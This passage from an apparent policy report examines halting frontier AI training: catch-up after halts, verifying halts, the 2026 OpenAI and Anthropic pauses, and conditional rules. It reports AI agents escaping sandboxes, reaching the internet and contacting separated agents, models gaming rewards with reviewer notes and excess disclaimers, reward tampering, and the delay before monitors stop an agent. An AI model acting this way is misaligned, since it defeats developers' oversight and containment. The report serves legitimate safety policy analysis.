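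An American halt would also not affect the open-weight models already in circulation. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Catch-up after a halt

When training resumes after a halt, capability may rise faster than before, because some of what goes into building a model kept improving during the halt. People often call this "overhang".

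| What a new model needs | During a halt on training runs |
|---|---|
| Chips | Factories keep making them and companies can keep installing them |
| Methods | Researchers keep improving them in small experiments |
| Data and RL tasks | Companies keep collecting and building them |
| Lessons from large training runs | Stop |
| Research help from newer models | Stops |

Let $a$ be the progress that the developer regains on resuming, divided by the progress it gave up. After a halt of $D$ months, the developer is still

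$$(1-a)D \text{ months}$$

behind where it would have been. If $a$ is 1, it has caught up completely. If $a$ is more than 1, the halt has left it further ahead than if it had never stopped.

The estimates for China allow a rough guess at how much chips alone contribute. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so if those are worth 13 months, one doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the developer has twice as much after a six-month halt and regains about 3.25 of the six months, so $a$ is about 0.54. On Epoch's index, the halt sets the developer back 7 points, and the first new model regains 3.8 of them.

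Better methods and data could supply the remaining 2.75 months if that work continued at its normal pace. The jump would exceed the progress lost only if the halt sped up some of this work. For example, the developer might move B's engineers to research on training methods. If that made methods and data improve 50 percent faster, the developer would regain about 7.4 months of progress after a six-month halt.

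There are several reasons to expect less than this. A company that leaves its chips idle for six months has more chips afterwards but can't recover the missed computing time. Small experiments may not reveal problems that appear only in large runs. Investors may pay for fewer chips if they don't know when training will resume. In notes to his essay, Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during its delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that this research will offset some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. That is Anthropic's own forecast, since the new model does not exist yet.

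A company that halts alone can also catch up by copying its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies released their own.

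If a company catches up even partially after a halt, its next model can be a larger step than usual. A new model ordinarily takes the lead on Epoch's index three or four times in six months, and testers can examine each one. After a halt, the company might make much of that progress in a single model. Assessing the existing model would then reveal less about the next one, and so remove less of its risk. A regulator could limit the size of the first training run after a halt, or extend the halt to chips and research on methods, as some advocates want.

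### Checking that nobody is training

To check a halt, inspectors have to find the chips and learn how people are using them. New chips are easier to track because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. According to *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, ASML makes about 60 of these machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests watching for new chip factories and inspecting existing ones. Inspectors could use satellite images and electricity use to confirm that a factory had shut down. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that factories could keep making phone chips, because inspectors can tell these from AI chips.

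The chips already in use are harder to control, even if governments can locate 99.9 percent of them, as Krueger and his co-authors estimate. Suppose there are 20 million AI chips, so that 20,000 stay hidden. If each performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, they can together perform $8 \times 10^{18}$. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations for training GPT-5. The hidden chips could do that in

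$$\frac{6.6 \times 10^{25}}{8 \times 10^{18}} \approx 8.3 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 95 \text{ days}$$

A developer that broke the halt would not take the lead by training a model at the level of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. But with better methods, the same chips could train a stronger model each year, so whoever enforces a long halt has to keep looking for those chips.

Electricity use can help inspectors find large sites. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling, a million chips need 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. The 20,000 hidden chips need only 30 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use. Inspectors can also learn little from power use about what the chips are doing. A data centre that trains B may look much like one that runs A for customers, especially during RL, when many copies of the model attempt tasks. To tell the two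 apart, inspectors would need access to the company's records, or the company would need to use chips that can run only approved models.

Another possibility is to build an off-switch into each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that generates a random number and needs a licence for that number, signed with an authority's secret key. The chip checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. An old licence has about a 1 in $10^{25}$ chance of matching a new number. The design assumes about two licences a day, so if the authority stopped signing, the chips would presumably stop within a day. This would quickly enforce a halt on future chips, but not on those already installed.

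The checks also have to work before a cheater reaches a dangerous capability. *AI breakout time* takes its solution from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the essay recommends two to three years, because progress is harder to predict and each model helps to build the next. Yet its author thinks AI capable of fully improving itself is only one to two years away at the present rate. The essay therefore suggests destroying the weights of the strongest existing models.

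Even so, halting new training may not by itself leave enough time to catch a cheater. A cheater could start from the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind. Adding this lag to one or two years gives about 18 to 32 months at the present pace, so the lower estimates fall short of two years. On this view, limits on how many chips anyone may hold would have to provide the remaining time.

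### Whether an international halt is possible

Advocates of a halt see displacement as a reason to include every country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is international for this reason, and Krueger claims that a pause based on inference-only chips would not require trusting China. These chips could not train new models even if someone stole or smuggled them. This is a good answer to the worry about new chips, but it depends on governments finding and replacing the old ones.

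Anthropic has called for a way to agree on a collective slowdown, with companies checking on each other. But in a passage the Los Angeles Times quotes, it warns that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A developer that kept training in secret could take the lead.

The two governments would also have to agree on where to stop. If each country stays at its present level, China remains about seven months behind and may object, as Pakistan does to a ban on producing fissile material. *AI breakout time* mentions letting the followers catch up before they stop instead. That would allow months of further Chinese training and end the American lead, which many people in Washington would reject. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI, so Anthropic is unlikely to support parity.

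*AI breakout time* is more hopeful because the United States reached a nuclear deal with Iran, which the author considers a much less trustworthy adversary than China. The deal later broke down, for reasons the author thinks had little to do with its design. But an AI agreement would also face changes of government, and a country that left it could resume training with whatever chips it still had.

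Advocates of a halt that lasts until people know how to build safe AI need an agreement of this kind, because such a halt could easily outlast the American lead. A three-month halt would need all the leading US companies to stop together, which a US law could require, but it would not need China's consent.

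## What happened when developers stopped training first

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training in 2026, although no law required it and no rival had promised to do the same. Neither fully followed the halt-first ordering, because neither waited until it had assessed and repaired the models it was already selling. But their halts give some evidence of what a company finds when it stops training and how it decides to start again.

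Most of the details come from the companies themselves, mainly from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Agents had broken into its research systems and Hugging Face | RL on the latest models it planned to release | Tests of new safeguards, some other research | Two weeks |
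| OpenAI, largest RL run | The same, plus signs of Astra's skill at hacking | A run for future versions of Astra | Smaller runs | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet | RL and internal use of frontier models | Tests of its defences by AI agents | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, riskier RL tasks | Other RL | Several weeks for RL |
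| Anthropic, November | None | Pre-training of its next model | Smaller experiments, sales of finished models | At least six weeks, to January |

### Where OpenAI's chips went

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that runs its training containers, the isolated environments in which models practise tasks. It soon restored a limited version, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), models of Astra's class still did some reinforcement learning between then and 6 August, mostly to test the new safeguards.

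On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems with nobody guiding it. From then on, Astra could run only in more secure environments, and a good deal of work stopped until engineers had moved it there. Over the following week, the number of chips doing RL on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 percent. The number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. If $A$ is Astra's share before the fall and $O$ is the share of the other models, then

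$$0.172\,O \approx 0.85 \times 0.592\,A, \quad\text{so}\quad O \approx 2.9A$$

Astra therefore initially had about a quarter of these chips, and total use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI attributes the small drop to researchers finding other uses for the chips. So stopping work on one dangerous model hardly reduced the company's overall training. Stopping could still have improved safety if the other models were much weaker than Astra, but researchers may later use methods developed on a weaker model in a stronger one.

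The restrictions also delayed safety research, because it used the same environments as other work. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first. That order was sensible, and a general halt would need a similar rule. Otherwise, the people who should be studying the model after an accident may be unable to run it.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the two-week halt did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work uses. With a fixed number of chips, the company would get through about 17 percent less of that work, equivalent to losing two months a year.

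### Small runs before the large one

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer than the rest. Meanwhile it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to see how they behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Forkast reports that on 18 August Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of safety and alignment, said that "we are very far from everything running back to normal." The large run restarted ten days later, 39 days after the container service had shut down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company's new safety and security requirements were in place by then. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

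So OpenAI used training to decide whether more training was safe. A halt on all training runs would have prevented this. Exempting small runs would solve the problem if their results predict what happens in large ones.

A small training run may not reveal problems that would appear in a large one, even if the model is the same. Suppose a model tries to break out of its environment once in every 100,000 attempts at a task. A small run with 10,000 attempts would have a less than 10 percent chance of including an escape attempt, while a large run with 10 million attempts would include about 100. A large run may also make the model capable of things it could not do before.

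For rare faults, a good monitor matters more than a small run that shows no problems. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could therefore have up to an hour before being stopped, about as long as OpenAI's long-horizon model needed to find a weakness in its sandbox.

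OpenAI published encouraging test results four days after the restart. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

I doubt the halt explains much of this improvement, because OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, including changes to pre-training. Also, the results are for Astra, while the large run was for its future versions. A score of zero, like a record of harmless training runs, is less reassuring than it sounds unless there were many tests.

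OpenAI set the requirements and decided when it had met them. A White House official told reporters that the company had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but this did not mean OpenAI needed the government's approval. While the company held back the training of Astra's successors, it was preparing to sell Astra, which it released on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had built Astra with its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 chips.

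### Testing the defences before restarting

Less than a month after the large run restarted, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company contained the incident and stopped RL and internal use of its frontier models. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the halt ended on 1 October after 11 days, so it must have begun around 20 September.

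OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They also found ways to communicate with agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Engineers patched the software and tightened the network restrictions, and OpenAI blocked internet access for frontier training before resuming the training.

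One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. An attacker could have used it to run code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's programmers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw, so the testing also made other companies safer.

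Of the 2026 halts, this one is the best evidence for stopping first. OpenAI stopped training, looked for weaknesses, found some it had not known about, and fixed them before resuming. It could have run the same tests while training continued, but models in training might then have found the weaknesses before engineers fixed them. The tests relied on capable agents to attack the defences. If the halt had covered all use of such agents, people would have had to do the work more slowly.

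The September incident is also evidence that OpenAI restarted too early in August. By then, the company had begun adding network controls so that a single compromise would not let a model reach the internet. Its requirements for the large run were in place, but its defences still had gaps. Even after the September tests, OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a harder route might still exist.

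A developer can estimate how many weaknesses its tests missed by planting known ones before the tests begin. If OpenAI had hidden 20 weaknesses in its systems and the agents had found 16, they would probably have found about 80 percent of the real ones too, as long as the planted ones were equally hard to find. A company could then make its restart depend on that percentage.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. Outside reviewers found further weaknesses in its internal systems in 2026 but had not verified the repairs. The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident did not cover the halt. Redwood Research (2026) states that the investigation mostly concerned 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

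### Anthropic's repairs to its training tasks

Fortune (2026) reports that both companies identified their RL environments as part of the problem. An RL environment is a task with its tools, data and scoring, and a faulty one may reward cheating. Anthropic had already stopped work twice before the summer because of such faults.

In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward that Anthropic had intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and resumed from a version saved before the model had learned these habits. If staff had noticed only after several months of training, going back would have meant discarding much more work.

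The second case was larger. By spring, Anthropic was creating new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process, found problems in over 10 percent of the environments, and fixed those environments before putting them back.

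Unchecked tasks were accumulating, so Anthropic stopped adding new ones until its reviewers had caught up, without having to stop every training run. This came closer than any of the other halts to addressing the problem at its source, but it only partly worked. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

A later experiment suggests what the April work may have prevented. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none behaved as badly. But the experiment concentrated the faulty environments in one model's training, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do when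 mixed with a much larger number of sound ones.

In early April Anthropic had also begun a company-wide effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to this and related work, took some researchers off pre-training and RL, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents it disclosed in July had happened. Developers can therefore meet every criterion for ending a halt without making the next accident less likely, if the criteria don't cover the work where it would happen.

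After the July disclosure, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier RL environments for several weeks. During that time it built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test before the action takes place. For RL, it had to modify the software so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL were running again. Some high-risk environments still needed human review or an updated version of the software.

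Anthropic, like OpenAI, had to stop some safety assessments because they had become dangerous. During the halt, Anthropic checked transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach unauthorized outside resources. Models had exploited several configuration mistakes but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox.

In a later, more worrying analysis, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since used what it learned from these real accidents to add new tests. One is a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, which checks whether the model gives up or breaks the rules.

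### A delay with no incident behind it

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pre-training run from November to January is the closest match to this report's question, because it delays a new model before training begins. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. According to WSOC-TV, he said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

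In September, Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention has time to keep up, and use the extra time wisely. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and will move more than 100 others, including people who led work on capabilities. If they actually work on safety, they won't spend the delay making existing models more capable.

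The harshest criticism comes from Tech Trenches, a blog by someone who uses AI coding agents every day. The blogger writes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts, and that "there is no version of this calendar that anyone else can audit." Anthropic also decides for itself when it has done enough.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, as a recent decision to postpone pre-training by "more than a month". It described the delay there as a business risk, then five weeks later, after the listing, as an example of responsible behaviour. The blogger accepts that a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus is probably the best evidence of the delay available to outsiders, though it also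 comes from the company.

The other complaint is that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November. The delay covers only pre-training, so these releases don't contradict it, but they mean customers would notice little at first. The commercial cost comes later, when the postponed model would have been ready.

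Anthropic did accept some losses from earlier delays. Eadicicco quotes Amodei on "costly delays" from withholding models from internal use as well as from customers. Amodei also claims that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. The 15.9 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day he announced the latest delay suggests that investors weren't alarmed, but it isn't a good measure of the delay's cost either, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

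thezvi is less suspicious but not reassured. In thezvi's view, Anthropic sometimes gives up a short-term advantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances force its hand in ways that outsiders can't easily see. An outsider can't rule out, for example, that the chips for the November run would have been late anyway.

### How much a few self-reported halts can show

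These halts refute the simplest objection, that a leading AI company cannot afford to stop at all. OpenAI stopped its most important RL run for weeks and still released Astra soon afterwards. The halts are also weak evidence against the worry that a temporary halt will become permanent, since every training halt that either company had begun by September ended, or mostly ended, within weeks. But the companies could end these halts whenever they chose and had strong commercial reasons to do so, whereas a government ban might last much longer.

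It is harder to say whether the halts reduced the danger. Both companies found faults and report that they fixed many of them. Nobody knows how many they would have found without stopping, because no similar company kept training while it did the same tests. The companies also choose which halts to announce. If one stopped, found nothing and didn't announce it, the public record would make halts look more productive than they are.

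The amount of progress lost is just as uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, even though the company had suspended some of its RL for several weeks that summer. The suspension may have been too small to matter, or progress might have been even faster without it, and METR's estimate is too rough to tell which.

None of the halts tested the most demanding part of the halt-first approach, which is to delay a new training run until the company has repaired its existing system. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly repaired the places where they train and test models. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that measure, the length of a halt matters less than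 who sets the standard and who checks that it is met, and in 2026 each company did both for itself.

Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could check much of this. Before a halt, the company could give them its training schedule and a list of what it must fix. During the halt, they could see which jobs the chips were running, and before the restart they could retry the old attacks. They could then confirm that the company had stopped and that its repairs worked, without publishing anything useful to a rival.

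## Orderings that do not begin with a general halt

Most of the 2026 halts began after something had gone wrong. A company could instead decide beforehand what would make it stop, get approval before each run, or limit how quickly one model helps to build the next. Under any of these rules, B might start on Monday, before the testers have finished with A.

### Stopping when a test goes badly

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out a conditional halt for all frontier developers. For A, their five steps would be:

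1. Testers check A for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make a biological weapon.
2. If A fails, the company stops training it and stops offering it to customers. It also puts off similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers hear of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The company isolates A, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
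5. Everyone resumes once certain safety thresholds are met.

If A passes, B starts and nobody else is affected. If A fails, the scheme is stricter than halting first, because A comes off the market and competitors have to stop too. They might stop because of public pressure, an agreement, contracts with a shared auditor, or a legal requirement. Rivals who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, but Alaga and Schuett think a shared auditor who tells them about the failure could avoid part of this problem.

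Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but don't say how dangerous that is. They want a very high threshold because stopping is disruptive, but not one so high that dangerous models pass. They also don't define what counts as a similar model. B probably resembles A in design and training data, but the company could argue that a new training method makes it different. The scheme also needs an exemption for repairs, since step 2 stops the fine-tuning that step 4 may require.

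### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's 2023 promise to halt dangerous work, set out in its Responsible Scaling Policy, was also conditional. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early policies of this kind set conditions for halting both development and deployment if the developer's safeguards could not manage the risks. They typically provided for tests during training and before and after deployment.

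Since February 2026 the promise has applied only when Anthropic has a significant lead over a competitor, presumably because a company without such a lead gains little from stopping alone. The new wording does not account for the accidents that a lone halt would prevent. It also frees Anthropic from the promise when the race is closest, which is probably when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

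Amodei still promises to stop if Anthropic decides that nobody can build AI safely, but the promise includes no test or threshold. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out.

Other developers have loosened their rules too. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety policies and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and they left out weakenings more often than improvements. A language model did the first round of coding and no other person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages may be off. Anthropic is more open than most and has published a marked-up comparison for every revision since version 2.2 of its policy. Outsiders could see what it changed,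 but they couldn't hold it to the old version.

If the company can rewrite the rule for a conditional halt once a bad result looks likely, the testers' finding may never lead to a halt. A law or a contract with other developers would make the rule harder to rewrite.

### What the trigger misses and what it spares

The main objection to waiting for a bad result is that the danger may come before the result, or that the test may miss it. Let $q$ be the share of a run's danger that arrives before the result, for example from accidents in training, and let $s$ be the chance that the test catches a dangerous model. If stopping removes all the later danger, the share that remains is

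$$q + (1-q)(1-s)$$

In the earlier invented case, one run in 20 adds 20 points of catastrophe risk and the others add none, an average of 1 point a run. If $q$ is 25 percent and $s$ is 80 percent, the conditional halt leaves 0.4 points a run. If models often recognise the test and $s$ falls to 30 percent, the halt leaves almost 0.8. Testing versions saved during training would lower $q$, but it would not help if the test is poor.

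A halt triggered by a failed test would still spare most harmless runs. Suppose one run in 20 is dangerous, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly fails 10% of harmless ones. In 20 runs, it would stop an average of 1.9 harmless runs and 0.8 dangerous ones, or 2.7 in total, while a halt before every run would stop all 20. That is a large advantage if each halt lasts months, but a much smaller one if the dangerous run can do irreversible harm before anyone tests the model.

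A late finding is also useless against published weights, so Alaga and Schuett would not let participating developers publish those of frontier models.

In most conditional schemes an unclear result lets training continue, but under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts, staff stop if they are still unsure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the rule covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Stopping when in doubt causes little delay if staff can settle the matter in an afternoon. For a three-month assessment of A, the same rule would be very close to halting first.

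### Approval before each run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further than a trigger, arguing that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, that documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

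The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the documentation should cover. Staff and AI agents would check the training tasks, and graders would penalise cheating without seeing the model's reasoning. Engineers would use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox, keep tamper-proof records, and run a monitor that can pause the run automatically. The guidelines cover only RL, so on Monday the company would need the documentation for a large RL run on A, but would not need it for B until B moved from pre-training to RL.

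By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither body is an outside regulator.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden of proof on developers, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy. This is harder before training. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about deploying a system in a given context, but B does not exist yet on Monday. The company has to argue from A's behaviour, from small runs, and from how well its training environment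 would contain a misbehaving model. So A's unfinished assessment may delay B after all, if A provides the best evidence about B.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

Amodei wants some of this required by law. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to have the power to block training and internal use as well. Diario TI reports that companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

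thezvi supports independent audits of the assessments, but asks who would do them and who would decide whether an assessment was good enough. A company that only wanted to satisfy the law could probably write something that did. thezvi accuses Anthropic of already keeping one safety framework for California's law and another for real use. Evaluators inside the company could check an assessment against what staff actually do, which seems a better safeguard than more detailed forms.

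Whether this amounts to halting first with exceptions depends on what happens if the regulator does nothing. If no run may start without a permit, every run is halted by default and each permit is an exception. Deepwater drillers were in this position after their moratorium ended, while they waited for permits. The part of Amodei's outline that lets regulators block a run apparently allows training to go ahead unless they act, which is closer to assessing first.

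Even a strict permit system need not stop training for long. Suppose a company does four frontier runs a year, each lasting 13 weeks, and a review takes six weeks. If each review has to wait for the previous model to finish training, a cycle takes 19 weeks, and the company manages about 2.7 runs a year. If reviewers can work during the previous run, the company may lose no time, but the reviewers will know less about the previous model.

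### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Anthropic's rule keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on more capable successors for 14 days. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that models cleared for internal use may still do security and safety research during that period. Amodei's proposed law would set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which an agency could extend.

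A's 14 days ended long ago, so the company can start B on Monday and use A to help. Once B is trained, staff keep using A for capability research until B's own 14 days are over. The wait gives testers some time with B before staff use it to speed up other work, but 14 days is shorter than the three-week exercises that outside evaluators carried out at Anthropic and OpenAI. Ninety days is about as long as a substantial assessment takes from start to publication.

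Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waits in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide an extra year or two.

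| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to superintelligence in the model | 37 days | 126 days |
| Delay for each day of waiting | 2.6 days | 2.1 days |

At 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days, and probably longer, because each additional day of waiting adds less delay. These numbers depend on a forecast of how much AI will accelerate research, which nobody can check yet. But it seems sound to expect a small effect, because a model that is nearly as good can do nearly the same work.

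Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50, and he advises stopping the car. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that it may lengthen the wait over time. Two weeks gives safety research very little extra time. The wait is more useful as a test of whether a company can keep its researchers away from its best model, which a longer wait would also require.

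### Limits based on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. He would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity over $n$ tokens is

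$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Lower scores are better. A score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.70 means about 50 percent.

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) gives OpenAI's scores on text from its own codebase that the company had kept out of training.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity |
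|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

If the limit were 0.70 and the company forecast a score of 0.72 for B, B could start on Monday. If the forecast were 0.69, B would have to wait until researchers reached an agreed milestone, such as a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This halt would begin at a given level of capability instead of on a given day. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki named no first limit or start date, so B can go ahead for now.

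A limit of this kind also needs a score that is comparable across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and for each the sum of $-\ln p_i$ is 120. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, they score 0.80 and 0.60, and the second seems to have crossed the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still need to use the same test text.

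Pachocki himself mentions a more serious weakness. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so the company could make A much more dangerous through RL or better tools while hardly changing its score. Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" allows for this, but he would have to say which ones.

Amodei similarly proposes blocking models that cross a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power, and that an agency such as CAISI would set them. He gives no numbers either.

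### The AI Futures Project's options

Gan sets out four options from the AI Futures Project. One begins with a halt, since it would temporarily pause work on improving frontier capabilities and use all computing power to serve customers. The other three would let new training runs go ahead under limits.

Under compute floors, the company would spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research. At most 5 percent would remain for research on capabilities, down from 50 percent in Gan's scenario. He assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power, so speed would initially fall to

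$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{0.50}} \approx 32\%$$

of its former level. B would start on Monday and take much longer. If the company's computing power doubled every six months, then after about 20 months the 5 percent would equal the amount it had used for this research before the floors. The floors would slow the company a good deal, but 25 percent for safety achieves little if the money goes to weak research, or if staff relabel capability work as safety work.

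Another option would require researchers to use a model that is at least nine months old. This is much stricter than Anthropic's wait, and it would affect A as well as B. If A finished training four months ago, engineers would have to stop using it to develop B and go back to A's predecessor for another five months, though customers could keep using A.

The remaining option caps existential risk at, for example, 1 percent per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. In the invented example A carries 0.2 points a month and the step to B carries 1.0. If the step's risk is spread evenly over $n$ months of training, the company stays under the cap when

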